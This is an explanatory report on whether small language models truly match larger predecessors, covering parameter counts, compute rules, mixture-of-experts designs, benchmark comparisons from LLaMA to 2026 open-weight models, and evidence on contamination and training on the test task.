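# Small language models that match larger predecessors: the evidence on capability per parameter

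## Parameters, training and tests: the background

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It answers questions, translates and writes code by making that prediction over and over. People describe a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers inside it that are set by training. For years, parameter count was a fair guide to how good a model was. It is a weaker guide now, because on some tests a new model can match an older one with ten or more times as many parameters. The significance of such a match depends on what parameters do, how training sets them, and what the tests measure.

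### What a parameter is

A model handles text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Every token in the model's fixed vocabulary has its own list of numbers. The model takes the lists for the text so far, combines them with its parameters through multiplication and addition, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

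The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as the numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Most are "weights", each of which sets the strength of one connection between two nodes of the network. A model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion such numbers, which collectively store whatever it has learned about grammar, chemistry or French history.

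Almost all current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token by itself. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico puts roughly 38% of a typical mid-sized model's parameters in attention layers and 50% in feed-forward layers, with most of the rest in the vocabulary table. The shares vary a good deal between models. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts 8.5 billion feed-forward parameters, 4.2 billion attention parameters and 0.3 billion vocabulary parameters in Meta's Llama 2 13B.

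### Pretraining and post-training

The parameters start out as random numbers, so the untrained model produces gibberish. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of general text. At each position, the model gives its probabilities for the next token. An algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would make the actual next token more probable, then adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. The process repeats with the next batch of text. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that go through billions or trillions of examples and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a "base model", which continues text fluently but doesn't work well as an assistant.

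Post-training turns a base model into one that follows instructions. Developers train the base model on instructions paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In distillation, a larger model supplies these answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs.

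Post-training ordinarily changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so a 7-billion-parameter model still has 7 billion parameters afterwards. The count therefore measures the model's capacity, but not how well the developer has used it.

### What loss and benchmark scores measure

During pretraining, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it was one tenth, the loss is about 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens of text it did not train on. A model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 if it gave every token the same probability, and zero if it always gave the correct token a probability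 of one.

Loss falls smoothly as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of widely varying sizes and found that, given ample data and training time, each doubling of the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. That regularity probably did a lot to make people treat parameter count as a measure of ability.

Because people want models to solve problems, developers report benchmark scores as well as loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other, because loss is averaged over every token of ordinary prose, while a benchmark score depends only on whether particular answers are correct. For example, a model whose post-training included a lot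 of worked mathematics may gain a lot on a mathematics benchmark without predicting newspaper text any better.

Loss is also hard to compare between models. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and each prediction is harder for a model that splits text into longer pieces. Comparisons between developers and between years therefore rest mostly on benchmarks. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

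### Two rules of thumb for compute

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two formulas give the amount of arithmetic a model needs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters.

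Training takes more computation, because after each prediction the algorithm has to run backwards through the network to work out how to adjust it. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, explains why this backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward one. The algorithm needs one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the inputs to each layer, and each set takes about as much work as the original multiplication. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per token, so **training takes about 6ND operations**. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and researchers still use it, for example in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

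Here are both rules for a 7-billion and a 70-billion model, on the assumption that each trains on 2 trillion tokens:

| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6ND) | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The same, for a machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 970 days | about 9,700 days |
| One generated token (2N) | 14 billion FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
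| An answer of 500 tokens | 7 trillion FLOP | 70 trillion FLOP |

Dividing training compute, 6ND, by the compute per generated token, 2N, gives 3D, which does not depend on N. A model of any size trained on 2 trillion tokens will therefore have used as much compute in answering as in training once it has generated 6 trillion tokens. Popular models do reach that range. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts the cumulative cost of running models at about the initial cost of training them, and in some cases above it. A developer who expects heavy use thus has a strong reason to keep N small, even if that means a longer training run.

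Both rules are approximations that leave out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this work because their texts ran to 1,024 tokens. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, it equals all the other work in training when the text is about eight times as long as the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. A model with a width of 8,000 reaches that point at about 64,000 tokens, and small models reach it with shorter texts because they are narrower. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for models of the same proportions, in which the relative error of the 2N rule at a given text length is inversely proportional to the cube root of N. The error is therefore about 2.2 times as large for the 7-billion-parameter model as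 for the 70-billion one.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The models described so far are *dense*, meaning that every token passes through every parameter. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, typically two. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number that any one token passes through, called its active parameters.

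A dense model with 7 billion parameters might have 4.5 billion in its feed-forward layers and 2.5 billion elsewhere. If each feed-forward block is replaced by eight experts half its size, and each token passes through two of them, the model still uses 2.5 + (2 × 2.25) = 7 billion parameters per token, but it has 2.5 + (8 × 2.25) = 20.5 billion in total.

In the compute rules, N is the number of active parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already calculated compute this way, with one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The mixture in the example therefore uses 14 billion FLOP per token, the same as the dense model it came from. But it needs almost three times the memory, because the router may select any expert at any time and all of them must be loaded. The mixture is small by compute but not by memory, so anyone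 who claims that a small model has matched a large one needs to specify whether they are counting active or total parameters.

### Memory, speed and price

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes. The memory for a finished model in gigabytes is then twice its parameters in billions: 14 GB for 7 billion, 140 GB for 70 billion, and 41 GB for the 20.5-billion mixture. A data-centre card with 80 GB holds the 7-billion model easily, while the 70-billion model needs at least two. (Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, lowers all of these figures.)

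Running a model also takes memory for intermediate results, which the software keeps for all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. For Llama 2 13B at 16 bits, these results take up 6.7 GB once the text reaches 8,192 tokens, in addition to 26 GB for the parameters. Training needs far more memory, because the machine also has to hold the adjustments to the parameters and the running averages of those adjustments. *GPU Estimate*, a guide for users of the American research-computing programme NAIRR, allows about 40 GB per billion parameters. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 280 GB, or at least four 80 GB cards, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need 35 cards.

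A model's size also affects its speed, mostly because a chip must read every active parameter from memory to generate each token. Google's TPU v5e has 16 GB of memory, and each second it can read 820 billion bytes and perform 197 trillion operations. For the dense 7-billion-parameter model, the chip needs 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token but 17 milliseconds, some 240 times as long, to read the 14 GB of parameters. Memory speed therefore limits a single user to at most about 59 tokens per second. The 70-billion-parameter model would need at least nine of these chips to hold its parameters.

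A company that serves many customers can process their requests in batches, so that each parameter is fetched once and used for all of them. On the TPU v5e, reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 240 simultaneous requests. Beyond that point, the processing time per token depends on the amount of arithmetic, which is proportional to N. Someone running a model at home has no other users' requests to batch, so apart from quantization or a mixture-of-experts design, a smaller model is about the only way to get more speed out of the same machine.

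Companies can also speed up a model by splitting it over many chips, but the gain tails off because the chips lose time waiting for each other. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the research institute Epoch AI's own summary of Erdil's work, reports that the attainable speed of a dense model falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of its parameter count. Market figures from 2024 that Erdil cites fit this well. The fastest conventional provider served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. The larger model has 8.75 times the parameters, so the square-root rule predicts a slowdown by a factor of about 3.0. The actual factor was 2.7, and the price was 4.5 times as high. Those prices are old, but the ratios show what a developer or customer stands to gain from a smaller model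 that does the same job.

### What a match leaves open

Suppose a new 7-billion-parameter model gets the same benchmark score as an old 70-billion-parameter one, and both are dense. The new model needs a tenth of the memory and a tenth of the compute per token. But it may well have taken just as much compute to train, since 7 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens come to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. If it writes ten times as many tokens to reach each answer, each answer also takes as much compute as the old model's. And the score covers only the abilities the benchmark tests. The developer may have found a way to get more ability into each parameter, may have matched the old score through a longer training run or longer answers, or may have trained a model that is good at this kind of test and not much else. These explanations would have quite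 different implications for how fast AI is advancing and for what an ordinary computer can run.

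## What it means for a small model to match a larger one, with the main cases

The claim that a small model matches a large one can mean several things. In a *score match*, the two models get about the same result on one test. In a *profile match*, they do about equally well on many abilities, each tested separately. In a *cost match*, the small model gets the same result without costing more, counting every token it reads and writes. Nearly all announcements report score matches. But anyone replacing the large model with the small one needs a profile match, at least over the abilities they use, and probably a cost match too.

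### The same score with different abilities

*Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a clear example. The company's Intelligence Index combines the results of its own language model tests into one number. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 42 on this index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting.

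GPT-5 did much better than Qwen3.5 27B on questions of fact, scoring −10 against −42 on the company's AA-Omniscience test. The test adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen was well ahead on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, scoring 55 against GPT-5's 46. Qwen3.5 27B is therefore a score match for GPT-5 but not a profile match, and anyone who used it to look up facts would quickly notice the difference.

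OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but a similar gap appears within Alibaba's range. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 led the 27-billion-parameter version by only three points on the index (45 to 42), but by twelve on AA-Omniscience (−30 to −42).

Whether a small model matches a larger one's score depends on who chooses the test. Google claimed that its Gemma 4 31B outperforms the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in head-to-head comparisons, according to HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*. On the Intelligence Index, the Qwen model scored higher, about 42 to Gemma's 39. Both results could be right because they come from different tests.

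### The same score at a different cost

A small model can outscore a larger one but cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scores 20 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in November 2026, at an average of $3.53 and 28.8 minutes per task (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Scores on this version are much lower than in April because the tests are harder. Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines Lab with 975 billion parameters, scores 12 at $1.35 and 9.0 minutes per task (Artificial Analysis, *Inkling*). Qwen has 1/36 as many parameters as Inkling but costs 2.6 times as much per task.

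Models with similar scores can take very different amounts of time. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8 27B scores 10 and takes 13.3 minutes per task, while Inkling at its lower effort setting scores 11 and takes 3.8 minutes. These times depend on each provider's machines as well as on the models, so a match in speed can appear or disappear without any change in the models.

The cost of running a model includes the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. Over the whole index, Qwen3.8 27B wrote 128 million tokens and read 9.87 billion, presumably because an agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step. At the listed price of $3.00 per million, the written tokens cost $384. The tokens it read would cost $987 even if all of them qualified for the 80% discount on text the provider has already processed. A small model that needs more steps than a large one can therefore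 lose its price advantage even if each answer is short.

### LLaMA-13B and Phi-3-mini

Many researchers began to take small models seriously after Meta published LLaMA in February 2023. Its 13-billion-parameter version scored 46.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 43.9% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 of 2020. Meta reported that LLaMA-13B also beat GPT-3 on most of the other tests it compared. These results come closer to showing a match across a range of abilities than most later claims do, though Meta made the comparison itself.

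The most widely quoted pair is Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored about 69% on MMLU in April 2022. Two years later, Microsoft reported about the same score for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* used the two models to illustrate that between 2022 and 2024, the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU shrank 142-fold.

This ratio probably reflects PaLM's excess size as much as Phi-3-mini's efficiency. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in the spring of 2022, scored 67.5% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as Phi-3-mini has. A match looks more impressive when the older model was larger than it needed to be, and some of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 were much larger than necessary.

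### Small open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* also ranks current models on a second measure, the Progress Index. The index uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B led with 306 and 303. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scored 267, K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, scored 263, and Gemma 4 31B scored 254. Gemma 4 31B had been one of the two leading models in its class in April, so K2 Horizon 7B overtook it within about seven months with less than a quarter of its parameters.

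In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Willison, 2026). GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, 28 times as many as Qwen, and the DeepSeek model has 1.7 trillion, 63 times as many. Both were recent models at the time, so Qwen came close to much larger models of its own generation.

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B is dense and uses all 27 billion. Qwen3.8 27B needs 1/28 as much memory for its parameters as GLM-5.2 but does about two-thirds as much arithmetic per token.

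In some pairs, the smaller model does more arithmetic per token than the larger one. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-27B beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on nearly every coding test. The margin was 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The older model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while the new one uses all 27 billion and so does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic. The new model does need less memory, which matters much more to someone with one graphics card than to a company with a data centre.

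Gemma 4 26B A4B is a cleaner case. It has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and it scored 31 on the Intelligence Index in April. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B A22B scored 30 with nine times as many total parameters and more than five times as many active ones.

The makers of all these models knew before release which benchmarks people would use to judge them. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check with a new test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and can see. The test has 8,513 items in 46 types of task, and was given to 22 models, many of them years old, which could not have trained on the new questions. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, still beat Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, both from 2023. Within one family and release window, the larger model was more accurate, as with Qwen2.5-72B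 and Qwen2.5-7B. Extra parameters therefore still help when the training method stays the same, and small models catch up because the methods improve.

The table gives the main cases in order of the smaller model's release. The ratio of total parameters measures relative memory use, and the ratio of active parameters measures relative arithmetic per token. An active-parameter ratio below 1 means the "smaller" model does more arithmetic per token.

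| Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio, total | Ratio, active | Test | Scores, smaller v larger | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (Feb 2023) | GPT-3, 175B (2020) | 13 | 13 | MMLU | 46.9% v 43.9% | Meta's comparison |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (Apr 2024) | PaLM, 540B (Apr 2022) | 142 | 142 | MMLU | about 69% each | Each model's maker |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Sep 2024) | Mixtral-8x7B, 47B (Dec 2023) | 6 | 1.7 | CogToM | Smaller model higher | Tong and colleagues |
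| gpt-oss-20B (Aug 2025) | Qwen3 235B A22B (Apr 2025) | 11 | about 6 | Intelligence Index | about 24 v 20 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.5 27B (early 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B A10B (early 2026) | 4.5 | 0.4 | Intelligence Index | about 42 each | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (Apr 2026) | Qwen3 235B A22B (Jul 2025) | 9 | 5.5 | Intelligence Index | 31 v 30 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Apr 2026) | Qwen3.5 397B A17B (early 2026) | 15 | 0.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 v 76.2 | Alibaba |
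| Inkling Small, 276B A12B (Jul 2026) | Inkling, 975B A41B (Jul 2026) | 3.5 | 3.4 | Intelligence Index | 40 v 41 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Aug 2026) | GLM-5.2, 753B A40B (mid-2026) | 28 | 1.5 | Intelligence Index | 52 v 53 | Artificial Analysis, relayed by Willison |
| K2 Horizon 7B (by Nov 2026) | Gemma 4 31B (Apr 2026) | 4.4 | 4.4 | Progress Index | 263 v 254 | Artificial Analysis |

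(In these names, "A22B" means 22 billion active parameters.)

Scores on the Intelligence Index are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the company keeps changing the tests. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, warns that a difference between versions may reflect new tests as well as better models. Inkling's score fell from 41 in July to 12 in November. On the November version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, well above the median of 11 for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters and slightly below the median of 23 for those above 150 billion. So the best small models now do about as well as a typical large one on the harder tests, which is impressive but much less so than being "one point behind".

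### Inkling Small and its larger sibling

Inkling Small's match with Inkling is one of the best documented, because one developer made both models within a short period and the same outside company tested them on the same index. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling Small on 30 July. Both are open-weight mixture-of-experts models. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active, and Inkling Small has 276 billion, with 12 billion active. Inkling Small is therefore less than a third of Inkling's size on either count, which the company rounds down to "a quarter" in its announcement.

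On the July index Inkling Small scored 40 and Inkling 41. Inkling Small was ahead on several tests of reasoning and scientific coding:

| Test | Inkling Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 32% | 30% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89% | 87% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8% | 5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 55% | 55% |
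| τ³-Banking (a banking agent) | 15% | 24% |
| AA-Omniscience, share of answers correct | 31% | 40% |

Some of these leads are too small to be strong evidence. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. But the leads all favor Inkling Small, and the company reports that it stays ahead on Humanity's Last Exam no matter how much reasoning the two models are allowed.

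The agent results are mixed. Inkling Small fell well behind Inkling on τ³-Banking, but it led by 1,269 to 1,237 Elo on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks, and by 917 to 839 on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office assignments. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer its work about 55% and 61% of the time, respectively. However, on AA-Briefcase the two models met almost the same share of the marking criteria, 20% and 19%, and Artificial Analysis concluded that Inkling Small mostly presented its work better. It also finished in 34 turns on average, while Inkling took 81.

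Inkling Small clearly had less factual knowledge than Inkling. It scored −9 on AA-Omniscience, while Inkling scored 2. Inkling Small was slightly more cautious. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 57% wrongly and declined the rest, compared with 63% answered wrongly for Inkling. Out of 100 questions, Inkling Small got about 31 right and 39 wrong and declined 30, while Inkling got about 40 right and 38 wrong and declined 22.

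Inkling Small matches Inkling with less compute and at a lower price. In July, the two models generated almost the same number of tokens per task, about 24,000 and 25,000. At two operations per active parameter per token, Inkling Small used roughly 0.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per task and Inkling 2.1 × 10¹⁵. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* listed the smaller model at $1.20 per million output tokens, against $4.05 for Inkling. At their top settings, Inkling Small also scored 13 to Inkling's 12 and took less than half the time per task. That near-tie is weaker evidence than July's because parts of the newer index are too hard for models at this level, such as Terminal-Bench 4.1, where Inkling Small solves only 0.5% of tasks.

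Inkling Small caught up with the larger Inkling, but it had advantages that Inkling did not. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the company started training Inkling Small later, with a better mix of data and better training methods. It also used Inkling as a teacher during post-training, then spent two more weeks on reinforcement learning for coding agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the company could have skipped the large model, or that the two models would still be level if Inkling had received the same extra work.

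Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a successor to Inkling Small with 17 billion active parameters out of 594 billion, more than twice the original's total. The new model scores 31 on the newer index.

### Narrow specialists

A small model fine-tuned for one task belongs in a separate class. For example, OpenAI made Codex in 2021 by training a 12-billion-parameter GPT model further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved none. GPT-3's training data included little code, whereas Codex had extra training in exactly what the test measured, so the result doesn't show that Codex could match GPT-3 on other tasks.

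A small model fine-tuned for one task can match a larger model on that task. This is useful to anyone who needs only that task, since they can use a cheap model for it. But it is weak evidence about capability per parameter, because the larger model usually has not been fine-tuned for the task, and a fair comparison would require fine-tuning both.

Some models fall between single-task and general ability. VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for mathematics and code, covers more than one task but is far from general. DaisyRose-27B is a coding model that the company RadixArk released in November 2026 and made from Qwen3.8 27B by reinforcement learning alone. Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1 rose from 5.6 to 12.0. It also improved by 0.4 to 4 points on six other tests, including GPQA Diamond,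 so the training does not seem to have weakened its general abilities. RadixArk ran the tests itself, reported the better of two runs for each, and compared DaisyRose with its own base model rather than a larger one. The results show that a finished 27-billion-parameter model could still improve at coding, but they don't establish that it matches a larger model.

### Why closed models are poor evidence on size

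The companies behind the leading closed models no longer publish their parameter counts, so smaller models can't be compared with them by size. The table can include GPT-3 and PaLM because OpenAI and Google published those models' sizes. An Epoch AI dataset that runs to August 2025 has 25 entries for closed models but lists a size for only one, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The listed figure is 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

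If the estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, Llama 3 8B matched a model 225 times its size on GPQA Diamond within a year, scoring 30% against GPT-4's 31%. But both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test was too hard to tell the two models apart. In the same dataset, GPT-4 leads by 50 points on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. With that lead, voters would prefer GPT-4's answer about 57% of the time.

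A lower price does not establish that a model is smaller, though people tend to infer size from price when the size is unpublished. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at a 26% lower cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic may have fitted the same ability into a smaller model, but the lower cost could also come from shorter answers, fewer active parameters in a model of the same total size, better chips, fuller batches of requests or a lower profit margin. The same uncertainty applies to comparisons of GPT-6.1 Sol with the more expensive GPT-6 Astra, and of Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1.

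Open models, whose sizes and prices are both public, show that inferring a model's size from its price can go badly wrong. Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.00 per million output tokens, while Inkling Small, which has ten times as many parameters, costs $1.20. Price tracks active parameters more closely, since Qwen3.8 27B, Inkling Small and Inkling all cost 10 or 11 cents per million output tokens for each billion active parameters. But Meta's Muse Glimmer doesn't fit this pattern. It is slightly larger than Qwen3.8 27B but costs about half as much, at $0.23 per million tokens against $0.47 on a blended price for input and output.

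## Whether the test scores can be trusted

Almost every match in the previous section is based on benchmark scores, and a small model can reach a larger one's score without being equally able. Its training data may have included the test questions. Its developer may have trained it heavily on that type of question, reported only the tests it does well on, or tested it under easier conditions than the larger model. Researchers who looked for these effects, mainly on mathematics tests, found that scores often exaggerate how close a small model is to a large one, sometimes enough to change which is ahead. They also found that the small models have much of the ability their scores suggest.

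### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because researchers publish benchmarks online and developers train on text from the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search for test questions in three large text collections. In a web crawl from January 2025, the search found 3 of the 30 questions (10%) from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest. Two older mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, had relatively little contamination.

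Developers can search their own training data for test questions, but the search may not cover everything the model learned from. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500, and looked for paraphrases as well as exact copies, but it didn't check the text used to pretrain the underlying model. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that test questions can also arrive through distillation, so a small model may pick them up from its teacher. Many developers don't report any information about overlap between training and test data. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an October 2024 survey that found such information for only 9 of 30 prominent models.

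Contamination doesn't clearly favor small models. Larger models can memorize more text word for word, so the same leak may raise their scores more. But Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

### GSM1k

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Writers working for the data company Scale AI produced 2,108 new problems without help from any language model. They aimed for the same mix of difficulty as GSM8K, measured by the number of steps in each solution. Reviewers removed problems with errors or disputed answers, and the team then removed more so that the answers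 would be about as large as GSM8K's. The team kept the final set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, private.

The GSM1k problems seem to be equivalent to those in GSM8K. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

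The team ran more than 60 models on both sets. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Microsoft's small Phi models and most of the models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems in almost every version, while frontier models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did about equally well on both. The old test therefore favored some small models over the large ones they appeared to match:

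| Model | Parameters | GSM8K (public) | GSM1k (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not published | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Phi-2 had been slightly ahead of Llama 2 70B, a model 26 times its size, but fell four points behind on problems it could not have seen. That is still fairly close, and Phi-2 solved half of the problems. Phi-3-mini lost its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo but still matched it.

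Memorized questions probably explain only part of the drops in score. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and some models with large drops showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training problems that resembled GSM8K's, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

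### Practice for the test

A developer can raise a model's score without using any test questions, by training it on the same type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't regard it as cheating. But it makes comparisons between old and new models misleading, because developers began doing much more of it around the end of 2023, for example by adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text.

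One study divided 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. It used a regression to estimate how much higher the newer models scored than older ones with the same pretraining compute, then measured the gap again after fine-tuning every model on the same practice material for each test. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K.

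| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Only about 7% of the lead on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K remained, and neither remaining lead was statistically significant. The older models had improved far more with the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of it.

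Two further experiments support this explanation. First, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to copies of the older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Second, the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. These tests normally don't show the model the possible answers. Instead, the software checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. In that format, old and new models were level. When the answers were listed as options to pick from, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8. This means the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions without having noticeably more knowledge.

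Phi-3-mini and PaLM's similar MMLU scores are the best-known example of a small model matching a larger predecessor. Phi-3-mini is two years newer, so part of its score may well come from training on questions in the test's format.

However, the study compares models with equal training compute, not equal size. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, but it trained on more text, so the two took similar amounts of compute. A small new model can therefore really equal a large old one, but much of the gain may come from longer training, and developers may be getting little more from each unit of compute than before.

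One possible objection is that training on 600,000 worked problems may teach a model mathematics as well as familiarize it with the test. If so, the equal scores show that the newer models' advantage was easy to acquire, but they don't show that it was never real. Someone who uses a model as released benefits from the extra training whatever its source. But for a claim about capability per parameter, it matters a lot that a little fine-tuning would have given the old model the same advantage.

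Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid most of this objection with a method that needs only one problem with a known answer. They first train the model on that problem with reinforcement learning. Then they train it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel also trained them on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same on both halves.

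Various groups have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reasoning, and according to published figures, their versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After the base model and the fine-tuned versions had all been given the practice, the gap almost vanished. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead.

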